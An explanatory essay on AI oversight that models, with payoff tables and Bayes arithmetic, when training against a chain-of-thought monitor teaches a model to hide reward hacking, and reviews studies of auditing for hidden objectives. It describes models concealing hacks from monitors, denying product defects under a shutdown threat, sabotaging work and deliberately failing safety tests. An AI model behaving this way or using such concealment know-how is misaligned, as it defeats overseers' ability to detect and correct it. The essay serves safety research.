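A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a separate model that training doesn't change, like the frozen copy behind Goodfire's probes. But those probes scored the correction that the reader would see, while the monitor scores reasoning that comes before the answer. Training can therefore change the reasoning without changing the answer.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. When a model was trained strongly against a chain-of-thought monitor, it kept misbehaving, but its reasoning stopped revealing the misbehaviour.

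### Honest work, open hacking and concealed hacking

Suppose a coding model can handle a task in three ways. Honest work earns a baseline of 0 points. Open hacking earns 1 point, but the monitor catches it 90 percent of the time because the reasoning mentions the hack. Concealed hacking earns only 0.5 points, because a plan is harder to carry out when the model can't write it down, but the monitor catches it only 10 percent of the time. If the developer deducts P points for each catch, open hacking earns 1 − 0.9P on average and concealed hacking earns 0.5 − 0.1P.

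| Penalty | Honest work | Open hacking | Concealed hacking | Best for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Open hacking |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Open hacking |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.3 | Concealed hacking |
| 4 | 0 | −2.6 | 0.1 | Concealed hacking |
| 6 | 0 | −4.4 | −0.1 | Honest work |

Open hacking gets the highest reward when the penalty is below 0.625, concealed hacking when it is between 0.625 and 5, and honesty when it is above 5. If the model couldn't conceal its hacks, a penalty of 1.2 would be enough to make honesty the best strategy. A developer who had tested her monitor only on open hacks might choose 2 to be safe, and training would then favour a model that hacks every time and conceals it. Flags would fall from 90 percent of answers to 10 percent, so the penalty would appear to have worked. A penalty of 0.5 would have been better, because the model would still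 hack but she could see it.

Catching more open hacks doesn't lower the penalty needed for honesty. If the monitor catches all of them, concealment becomes a better choice than open hacking at a penalty of 0.56 instead of 0.625, and honesty still requires a penalty above 5. Catching 20 percent of concealed hacks instead of 10 lowers the threshold for honesty to 2.5. So does increasing the reward lost by concealing a hack from 0.5 to 0.75. If that loss exceeds about 0.89, concealment is never the best choice, and training favours honesty at any penalty above 1.11.

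If the monitor never catches concealed hacking, no penalty deters it, because it earns 0.5 however large P is. False alarms also weaken deterrence. If the monitor flags 2 percent of honest answers, honest work earns −0.02P, and P has to exceed 6.25 to deter concealed hacking. If it flags honest answers as often as concealed hacks, no penalty works, because raising P lowers both rewards equally and concealed hacking still earns 0.5 more than honest work.

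Training can only reinforce what the model tries, and the example leaves out how the model comes to try concealed hacking. If one answer in 100,000 is a concealed hack, a run of 10,000 answers has about a 10 percent chance of containing one. With a penalty of 2, the model in such a run would mostly encounter open hacking, which scores −0.8, and honest work, which scores 0, so it would probably end up honest. A run of 10 million answers would give the model many chances to discover that concealed hacking scores better than honest work. A moderate penalty is therefore more dangerous in long runs. It is also more dangerous under a light KL penalty, which let models in the lie-detector experiments move towards the lies that the detector missed. Raising the penalty in small steps is risky too, because the model spends part of the run in the range where concealment scores best.

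### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues took a different approach. They rewarded reasoning for being informative about the output that follows it, without using any monitor's verdict. For each prompt x, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The score of an output o with reasoning z is

(1/length of o) × [log π(o | x, z) − log(average of π(o | x, z_k))],

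where π is the probability the model gives to the output, and the average covers all the chains of thought z_k written for that prompt, including z itself.

Suppose a model attempts a question with a one-word answer four times. If an answer has an 80 percent chance after its own reasoning and a 10 percent chance after the reasoning from each of the other three attempts, the average is 27.5 percent and the score is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer has an 80 percent chance after all four, the score is 0 because the reasoning made no difference to it. Averaged over many outputs, the score estimates conditional mutual information, which is how much someone who already knows the prompt learns about the output from reading the reasoning.

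Training concentrates on the least informative reasoning, because the top quarter of scores for each prompt all count the same. The full method also limits how far the model can change which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. Without that limit, the model could raise its score by giving familiar phrases new meanings that no outside reader would know.

To test the method on a model that hid its misbehaviour, Anwar and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read the chain of thought. They kept the copy that hacked most, counting a program as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed the full set. They then retrained this copy for informative reasoning, without rewarding correct programs, and tested it on 192 new problems with four attempts at each.

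| | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks the monitor catches | False alarms | Missed hacks, as a share of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 85% |
| Retrained, no constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 5% |
| Retrained, with constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 17% |

The version without the constraint produced the fewest hacks, and the monitor caught the largest share of them, but this version isn't clearly better. About 69 percent of its programs failed even the visible tests, so code that didn't work replaced most of the hacking. Only 23 percent of the monitor's flags were right, compared with 77 percent with the constraint. The results without the constraint also varied a lot between the three training runs.

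Most of the improvement came from models reasoning differently, though some came from models revealing what they had previously hidden. Anwar and colleagues checked this by giving one model's reasoning to another model, which then wrote the program. When the original hacking model continued from the constrained models' reasoning, it solved 47.6 percent of the problems, almost as many as the constrained models did themselves. When the constrained models continued from the original model's reasoning, they solved 10.8 percent.

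The monitor also got better at spotting the hacks that remained. It had caught 9 of the original model's 663 hacks, and each constrained model still produced about 205. Even if the remaining hacks had included all nine that it caught before, it would have caught less than 5 percent of them.

In another experiment, a model learned concealment without any penalty. Using a method from Haskins and colleagues, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, on invented documents. Some taught it to hide product defects from customers, and others described a threat of shutdown and a monitor that read its reasoning. The trained model denied 56 percent of defects, and the monitor caught 40 percent of the denials. So a model may learn concealment from what it reads, and a developer can't rely on a short training run to prevent that. Retraining with the constraint that keeps a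 model near its starting point cut denials to 24.5 percent, of which the monitor caught 93 percent. Retraining without the constraint eliminated the denials. The constraint probably helped preserve working code in the first experiment and some of the dishonesty in this one.

Anwar and colleagues also tested models whose reasoning had become less readable after training that rewarded short reasoning. Developers often use such training because short reasoning takes less computing. After 200 steps of it, a judge model's rating of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Retraining recovered 56 percent of the loss while keeping 80 percent of the saving in length. The size of this gain is uncertain, because the paper's appendix lists the retrained model's rating as 3.47, slightly below the main text's figure of 3.48 before retraining. The two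 figures may come from different gradings.

The method also helped with a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors that read part of the model's reasoning predicted more accurately whether its response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, rose from 60–68 percent to 66–75 percent. A probe on the model's activations also improved, from 69–74 percent to 74–80 percent.

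The objective has limits that follow from its formula. It rewards reasoning that distinguishes one output from another, so the score stays near 0 if a model gives the same hacked answer every time. A model could also score well by drafting the whole program in its reasoning, which would show a monitor what the program does but not why the model chose it. Because the formula uses the model's own probabilities, the constraint discourages the model from inventing a private code but does nothing about one it already uses.

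Anwar and colleagues add that they induced the monitoring failures deliberately, so the gains may not extend to failures that arise naturally in more capable models. They did not test whether the gains survive further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor. They did check whether retraining gave a model more control over its reasoning, which would make evasion easier. On GPT-OSS-120B, they found no meaningful change once they accounted for the length of the reasoning.

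A developer could instead use the monitor to reward the model for being easy to read. Anwar and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to reward a monitor's accuracy brought limited and inconsistent gains. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses this kind of reward. A judge model reads the task and the reasoning and predicts whether the model will produce a certain outcome, such as a deliberately wrong answer. The same judge then checks the actual answer in a separate call. The model gets 4 points if the judge correctly predicts that the outcome will occur, gets 0 if the judge correctly predicts that it won't, and loses 2 if the judge is wrong in either direction.

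This removes the reward for concealment, but on these rewards alone a model does better by misbehaving openly than by behaving well. If the judge spots a share d of the deliberately wrong answers, such an answer earns 6d − 2 on average, which is positive once d exceeds a third. A right answer earns at most 0. *Learning to Be Monitored* has no separate reward for accuracy and acknowledges that nothing guarantees the model will stay accurate. That may be acceptable in an experiment on readable reasoning, but a developer who also wanted good behaviour would have to give more than 4 points for an honest answer.

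### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Whichever approach a developer takes, she needs to know whether the reasoning is still informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests covering 24 environments. Some change the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to the prompt, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the answer changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of a few theorems, and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest check whether the monitor can predict a property of the output that researchers can establish independently, such as whether it contains a reward hack.

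*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at the company, describes the tests in full. The company's researchers released most of the data with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). In its standard form, the main score, g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the share of good cases that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores 0.

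Like the area under the curve, the score doesn't measure how useful a monitor's flags are. Anwar and colleagues' models score about 0.44 by this formula without the constraint and 0.36 with it, although more than three-quarters of the flags on the unconstrained models were false. A developer who reviews every flag may prefer the lower-scoring model and monitor.

OpenAI gives a reason to expect readable reasoning as long as nobody penalises it. Training favours chains of thought that help the model reach a rewarded answer, and the model loses nothing by writing down a bad plan. The first row of the table in the three-option example shows this case, where the model loses half a point by concealing its plan and gains nothing.

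The first measurements were mostly consistent with this. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that two runs were limited evidence and that much larger runs might behave differently.

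The researchers also trained a family of models of different sizes. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls the extra computing and any loss of capability a "monitorability tax". It resembles a lender's spending on audits, except that it applies to every answer.

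Follow-up questions use fewer resources, because a developer can ask them only about answers that look suspicious. After the model answered, the researchers asked it questions such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Monitors learned more from the reasoning the model wrote before replying to these questions than from its replies. Penalising the model for what this reasoning reveals would presumably create the same incentive to conceal as before.

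### Keeping the graders away from the reasoning

In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker restated OpenAI's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to its frontier reasoning models' chains of thought, which the monitor sees. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the accompanying guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders and adjusting the graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test environment.

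Keeping graders from seeing a model's chain of thought is harder than it sounds. In a case that Redwood Research reviewed, OpenAI found that some of its graders had seen chains of thought by accident. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure on that model's chain of thought.

Astra's reasoning still became harder to monitor. The system card compares monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. It reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Astra is also much better at following instructions about what its chain of thought should or shouldn't contain. Unlike in earlier models, this ability increased markedly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, and doesn't think a change in architecture explains the difference.

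The system card also reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a version with reasoning switched off, but the ability affects the incentive to conceal hacking. In the three-option example, concealment lowers the model's payoff by 0.5 because the model has to manage without a written plan. If concealment lowers the payoff by only 0.1, concealed hacking has the highest payoff at any penalty from 0.125 to 9. A penalty that was too small to cause concealment in one model, or large enough to deter it from hacking, may therefore lead the next model to conceal its hacking.

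OpenAI's later study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) suggests that the trend will continue. It found that better text prediction in the first stage of training and some changes in architecture improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

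Both abilities are indirect measures, and a model that could hide its reasoning may never do so. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in separate tests. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But the monitors depend on the model's written reasoning, so part of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour.

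In response, OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also from November. The system card mentions work on training methods that would encourage monitorability without rewarding obfuscation. OpenAI is also letting Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, carry out a four-month assessment, whose terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether training gave models any incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Most of the evidence that OpenAI's graders do not score the reasoning has so far come from OpenAI, so Apollo's findings should carry more weight than another policy statement.

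### Correcting what a monitor finds

If a developer keeps the monitor's verdict out of the reward and does nothing else, every successful hack still earns reward. Training then makes hacking more common and produces a model that hacks and leaves a clear record of it. That record may not last, because *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as a cause of lost monitorability, separate from pressure by monitors or accidental grading of the reasoning. Leaving a faulty reward alone is therefore not a safe way to preserve the chain of thought.

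Some corrections still penalise the model's written reasoning indirectly. Having people review every flagged answer, and penalising only the hacks they confirm, prevents wrongful penalties. But reviewers still see 90 percent of open hacks and 10 percent of concealed ones, so the average rewards are the same as in the table. Removing flagged answers from the training data also favours concealment. The model would then learn from a tenth of the open hacks, which gives them an average of 0.1 points, and from nine-tenths of the concealed ones, which gives them 0.45.

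Repairing the task works better. If a flag leads the developer to a test that incorrect programs can pass, she can fix the test, and the hack will no longer be rewarded in any answer, whether or not the reasoning mentions it. A monitor used for this purpose doesn't have to catch most hacks. If 32 answers to the same task are concealed hacks and the monitor has a 10 percent chance of catching each, it has a 97 percent chance of catching at least one, provided its misses are independent. The drawback is that the developer has to understand and fix each fault, and some faults may have no easy fix.

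She can also penalise hacks that a check finds from the outputs alone. Suppose this check catches 40 percent of hacks, whether or not the reasoning reveals them. Open hacking then earns 1 − 0.4P and concealed hacking earns 0.5 − 0.4P, so concealing the plan always earns less than hacking openly, and honesty earns the most once the penalty exceeds 2.5. That is half the penalty required with the monitor that catches 90 percent of open hacks. A check that doesn't depend on the reasoning can therefore be better for setting rewards, even if it catches fewer open hacks.

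Penalties on outputs encourage hacks that leave no trace in the output. Anwar and colleagues cite evidence that training on outputs alone can also teach a model to obscure its reasoning, even on tasks it hasn't seen. The pressure to obscure reasoning seems likely to be weaker than under a direct penalty on the reasoning, but nobody has measured the difference on the largest models.

The hardest cases are those in which the outputs reveal nothing. If a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, its answers may look just like honest mistakes, and the chain of thought may contain the only evidence. A developer who finds such a plan in the reasoning can't fix the problem by repairing a test or checking the output more closely. She might penalise the reasoning after all, but whether that would work depends on how often the monitor catches plans that the model conceals. She can't infer this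 from the number of flags, which is low both for an honest model and for one that conceals well. In the checkpoint that Anwar and colleagues started from, no penalty would have made honesty the better choice for the model, because the monitor caught 1.4 percent of hacks and wrongly flagged 2.9 percent of other programs.

Treating such a flag as an alarm is usually safer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which activation probes, reviewing models and automated investigations lead to a human response before an incident escalates. A developer can stop the run, look for whatever in the training encouraged the plan, and start again from an earlier checkpoint. Restarting this way also selects for models that the monitor doesn't flag, but over a handful of runs, whereas a penalty in the reward selects for them over millions of answers.

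## Testing for hidden objectives compared with monitoring actions

An action monitor checks whether a particular answer or command is harmful. An audit for hidden objectives, which developers usually run before release, is meant to find out what a model's behaviour tends to bring about across many situations. The two checks can disagree, because a model with a bad objective may do nothing wrong for months and a model with a good one may delete the wrong folder by mistake. When a developer finds a model planning to fail a safety test, what the plan suggests about the model's other answers matters more than the failed test. Blocking that one answer does little good if whatever produced the plan is still there.

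### Why a menu of contracts reveals little about a model

The café owner can learn something about a manager's type without testing him. Suppose a careful manager has a good week 80 percent of the time and a careless one 50 percent. She offers every applicant a choice between a flat 600 a week and a contract that pays 400 plus a bonus of 300 for each good week. A careful applicant expects 640 a week from the bonus contract and takes it, while a careless one expects 550 and takes the flat wage. Economists call this screening. The principal designs a menu of contracts so that each type *chooses* a different one, and the choice reveals the type. Insurers do this when they offer a cheaper policy with a large deductible, which appeals mostly to careful drivers.

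An applicant's choice of contract is informative because he already knows how careful he is and will be bound by the contract he picks. A model's objective comes from training, and the developer chooses among versions. She could ask a model which of two reward schemes it prefers, but training shapes that answer too. If choosing the bonus contract earns reward, careful and careless versions will both learn to choose it. She also doesn't know what a hidden objective would lead a model to prefer, so she can't easily design a menu that separates good models from bad ones.

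Kaltenpoth and Müller use "screening" more broadly, to include the benchmarks a firm runs before adopting a model. Menus may still work between companies, because a vendor that knows its model is reliable should be more willing to sign a contract under which it pays for failures. But the model's developer has no better-informed party to offer a menu to, so she has to test the model.

### Discarding a flagged model or training it until it passes

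Suppose 2 percent of the models a developer might train have a bad objective, and the developer's audit flags 80 percent of bad models and 5 percent of good ones. Of 10,000 models, 200 are bad, and the audit flags 160 of them and 490 of the 9,800 good ones. A flag therefore raises the chance that a model is bad from 2 percent to about 25 percent. Among the 9,350 models that pass, 40 are bad, so a pass lowers the chance to about 0.4 percent.

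Most flagged models are good, so she may be reluctant to discard one. Suppose she patches it instead, and the patch stops the behaviour that the audit detected but doesn't change the objective. She then repeats the audit with new test cases, and for any given objective the result is independent of the first. Of the 160 flagged models that are bad, 32 pass the second audit, as do about 466 of the 490 that are good. A patched model that passes has about a 6 percent chance of being bad, roughly 15 times the chance for a model that passed the first audit, because the first flag is still evidence that the model is bad.

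She could also keep training the model on the audit until it is no longer flagged. If this teaches every flagged model to pass without changing its objective, she learns nothing about that objective from the second result.

| What the developer does after a flag | Chance that the model she ends up with is bad |
|---|---|
| Trains on the audit until the flag disappears, objective unchanged | 25% |
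| Patches the behaviour, objective unchanged, and the model passes an independent repeat | 6% |
| Discards the model and trains new ones until one passes | 0.4% |

If she trained all 650 flagged models until they passed, she would release all 200 bad models, as many as if she had never run the audit.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this argument with much worse odds. In its example, nine in ten ideas for training a model produce a misaligned one, and a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones. If the developer penalizes failing the test during training, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass, the chance of getting an aligned model probably stays at 10 percent. If she instead discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the chance rises to 50 percent. In the post's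 analogy, two people each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a phrase and probably finds one. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so anyone can look up the answer before reaching him.

Discarding models can be very expensive. Only 18 percent of models in the post's example pass the test, so the developer would need between five and six training runs on average to get a model with a 50 percent chance of being aligned. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise that chance to 90 percent, but fewer models would pass both tests.

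Discarding a flagged model also works only if a new run gives a fresh chance of a good objective. Suppose that the 2 percent applies to training recipes instead of single runs, and that a bad recipe produces a bad model every time. If the developer discards a flagged model and repeats the recipe, a new model that passes still has a 6 percent chance of being bad, the same as the patched one. In practice, a second run usually differs from the first in only a few settings, so the true figure is probably between 0.4 and 6 percent. To get the full benefit of discarding a model, she has to change whatever caused the problem, and she may not know what that was.

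A reply to the post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test can improve the model as well as spoil the test. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model which passes is aligned are

(chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes) × (odds of alignment before the test).

In the post's example, passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1. If training on the test makes it useless, the multiplier falls to 1. But if the same training also raises the share of aligned models above 50 percent, the developer is better off than if she had used the test only for evaluation. According to the reply, this is most likely early in training, when a model is too weak to fake a good result and its values may still be easy to shape. It recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to find out which training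 methods produce bad models.

The reply's algebra is right, but it doesn't show that training on any particular test has this benefit. To find out, a developer needs a second test that she has kept out of training. This is becoming a practical matter, because Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes having Claude train models to score better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy. Those models may have become more honest, but their scores on the same benchmarks are now weaker evidence of it.

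### When watching actions hides the type

Like an action monitor, a release audit often relies on evidence of what the model does. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that watching an agent's actions can make them less informative about his ability. Holmstrom had found that more information never hurts a principal who can base the agent's pay on it, but Prat's principal can't tie pay to results. She only decides whether to keep the agent, so he wants her to think he is able, although he doesn't know his own ability.

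Prat's numerical example can describe a fund manager deciding whether to buy a share. Half of all shares will rise, and half of all managers are skilled. A skilled manager recognises every share that will rise but can only guess about the others. An unskilled manager guesses about all of them.

If the investor sees only whether each decision turned out well, the manager does best to follow his own judgement. He is then right five times in eight. A success raises the investor's belief that the manager is skilled from 50 to 60 percent, and a failure lowers it to 40 percent.

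Now suppose she can also see what he decided, and expects him to follow his judgement.

| Decision | Share rises | Share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Buys | 67% | 50% |
| Doesn't buy | 0% | 50% |

The table gives the investor's belief that the manager is skilled. A skilled manager never misses a share that rises, so any manager who turns one down ruins his reputation, while buying a share that falls does his reputation no harm. Managers therefore buy even the shares they think will fall. Once every manager buys everything, decisions are right only half the time and the investor learns nothing about who is skilled.

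Seeing actions does this damage only when one choice is a much stronger sign of skill than the other. If a skilled manager could also recognise at least three-quarters of the shares that will fall, he would follow his judgement even with the investor watching, and she would learn more by seeing his decisions. Prat also found that the more often a principal sees consequences, the more actions she can safely observe, because the result is then likely to expose an agent who made the expected choice against his own judgement. This may explain why Sweden, which has an old and strong freedom-of-information law, releases the papers behind a government decision only after the decision takes effect. Such a delay works only if the principal keeps a promise not to look early, even though she would always learn more by looking once the agent has acted.

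Rewards in training can affect a model in much the same way that career concerns affect a person. If a monitor scores each action by how closely it resembles what a well-behaved model would do, training on those scores pushes models towards the same actions, whatever their objectives. Rewarding results instead, such as whether a program still works a month later, gives no credit for actions that only look right. However, while good results suggest that a fund manager is skilled, they don't rule out a bad objective in a model, which might produce excellent work until it has an opportunity for sabotage.

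An action monitor that only alerts people or blocks commands doesn't affect the audit's accuracy. A monitor whose flags are used in training weakens the audit if both look for the same signs. Suppose the audit catches 60 percent of bad models through harmful actions in test conversations and another 20 percent through the training data or activations, for a total of 80 percent. If training against the monitor removes the harmful actions but not the objectives, the audit catches only 20 percent. A model that passes then has a 1.7 percent chance of being bad, hardly better than the 2 percent chance before the audit. Such training could still be worthwhile if it corrected some of the objectives, but it would have to correct about three-quarters of them for a pass to be as reassuring as before. Penalizing written reasoning can similarly weaken an audit that reads the reasoning.

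### Auditors tested on planted behaviours

The 80 percent in these examples is an assumption. To measure an audit's catch rate, researchers need models they know are bad, so they usually train a model to behave badly and then ask an auditor to find the behaviour without telling them what it is.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested three automated auditors in this way. One of them investigated a model with a secret objective, using conversation, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools. Working alone, it found the objective in 13 percent of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. The rate rose to 42 percent when many copies worked in parallel and a further process combined their findings. Anthropic found that access to the model's internals and training data was key to success. The researchers had also used this model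 while developing the investigator, so the rates may be too high.

Of the other two auditors, one wrote tests for a behaviour that the researchers described to it, and 88 percent of its attempts produced a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other held hundreds of conversations looking for anything worrying and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read many transcripts to find them. Auditing is evidently much easier when the auditor knows what to look for, as it was for the regulator who knew where she and the lender disagreed.

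In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests or writing the expected test answers into its programs. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to admit to its behaviour. The milder of their two methods used only examples of evasive answers, while the stronger one also penalised confessions.

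The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The most effective added tool had another model write many varied passages of plain text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58 percent. A similar tool that had the target write the user's side of a conversation raised it to 53 percent, and one that forced the first words of the target's reply raised it to 52 percent. None of these tools needs access to the target's internals.

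Tools that read or altered the target's activations did worse overall, and whether they helped depended on how the target had been trained. The table averages over five such tools.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success with access to internals |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Milder | Up 6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
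| Invented documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

This auditor had a limited budget and sometimes followed false leads, so extra information could make it less successful, which should not happen to a rational auditor. When one tool pushed the target's activations towards honesty, the target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22 percent. In other cases a tool found the right evidence but the auditor missed its significance. For example, with the model that wrote the expected answers into its programs, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

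The tools sometimes made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone asked about specific laws. In the document-trained version with the milder training, the auditor found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The auditor also succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with two of the tools that needed only conversation.

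The two studies seem to disagree about the value of reading a model's internals, and the training method may be part of the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues based their document training on the method used to give the model its secret objective in Anthropic's earlier test, and the document-trained models were the ones where reading internals helped.

A developer can't use AuditBench's 58 percent in the Bayes calculation. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a model that has none. Naming the exact behaviour is also harder than noticing that something is wrong, although giving the auditor ten guesses makes it easier.

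In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting files, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher working with an automated auditor had two hours to tell them apart. He identified all five correctly and was more than 97 percent sure of each saboteur.

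The automated auditor on its own pointed to only one of the three. It had flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging its scores over thousands of conversations hid the evidence, because even the harmless versions misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. For a rare but serious fault, the worst few results can be much more informative than the average.

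Five models are too few to give reliable rates. An auditor that caught only 40 percent of saboteurs would catch all three about 6 percent of the time, and one that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would clear both harmless ones a quarter of the time. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model to be much harder to catch if it deliberately does slightly poor work, or if it recognises a test and behaves well until the test is over.

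### How realistic the planted behaviours are

A planted behaviour usually comes from briefly training a finished model on narrow data. An objective that arose on its own would probably develop over a much longer training run, alongside everything else the model learned. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, which may make planted behaviours unusually easy to find.

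How a model is trained also affects how well interpretability tools work on it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that showed the same planted quirk equally strongly but had learned it in different ways. (Researchers call models with planted quirks "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals.) Activation oracles did much better on some of these models than on others, and interpretability tools as a whole succeeded less often than earlier work had suggested. No training method was consistently the easiest to read across quirks, tools and models.

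In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a behaviour can damage the model in other ways. They examined 80 of the models with planted decision rules from the *Pando* study. These models scored 86 percent as well as the original model in conversation, and another model could often tell their written reasoning from the original's. Retraining them with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, repaired much of the damage.

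The damage affected how useful one interpretability tool appeared to be. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of a network into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 models from the *Lottery* study, its success at revealing the quirk had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a test of general knowledge. So a crudely planted behaviour can make a tool look worse than it is, while the traces that document training leaves in the activations can make a tool look better. Wang and colleagues suggest blending the trained weights with the original ones,

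new weights = (1 − q) × original + q × trained,

and choosing a q between 0 and 1 that keeps the planted behaviour while undoing as much of the damage as possible.

A more direct approach is to test the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an automated system look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names. The system then edited the prompt and reran the model to see which changes made the behaviour more or less common. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. It did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than by reading the conversation alone, even though the researchers had chosen tools that had helped auditors find planted behaviours.

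The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. That is a serious weakness for an audit of objectives, which largely means finding out why a model acts as it does. However, most of these behaviours were simple and visible in the conversation. A tool that reveals nothing new about a coding mistake might still detect a model thinking about how to conceal something. Karvonen and colleagues consider the tools worth using, but only as suggestive evidence about causes.

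The value of a pass depends heavily on the test's catch rate. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post, points out that a 97 percent pass rate means something quite different when a test catches 60 percent of failures than when it catches 99 percent. In the example with 2 percent bad models and a 5 percent false positive rate, a model that passes has a 0.85 percent chance of having a bad objective if the catch rate is 60 percent, and a 0.02 percent chance if it is 99 percent. Nobody yet knows the catch rate of an audit for a naturally arising objective, and it could well be below 60 percent.

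### Many small harms or one large one

Suppose a model with a bad objective would do 50 units of harm in its first year, either in 50 acts that do 1 unit each or in a single act that does all 50. If 2 percent of models are bad, the average harm is 1 unit per model released. The developer can run the release audit from the earlier example and replace any flagged model with a fresh one that passes. She can also use a weak action monitor, which detects one harmful act in ten after the damage is done, and withdraw the model after the first confirmed detection.

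| Checks | Average harm from 50 small acts | Average harm from one large act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Release audit | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Action monitor | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The weak monitor does as well as the audit against persistent small harms, because it gets 50 chances to catch the model and needs about ten on average, but it is useless against a single disaster. A monitor that stops commands before they run can do much better. If it blocked 90 percent of harmful acts, it would cut the expected harm from the single large act to 0.10, less than half of what remains with the audit. The 90 percent rate would have to hold for acts the model had learned to disguise, and a developer rarely has good evidence that it does.

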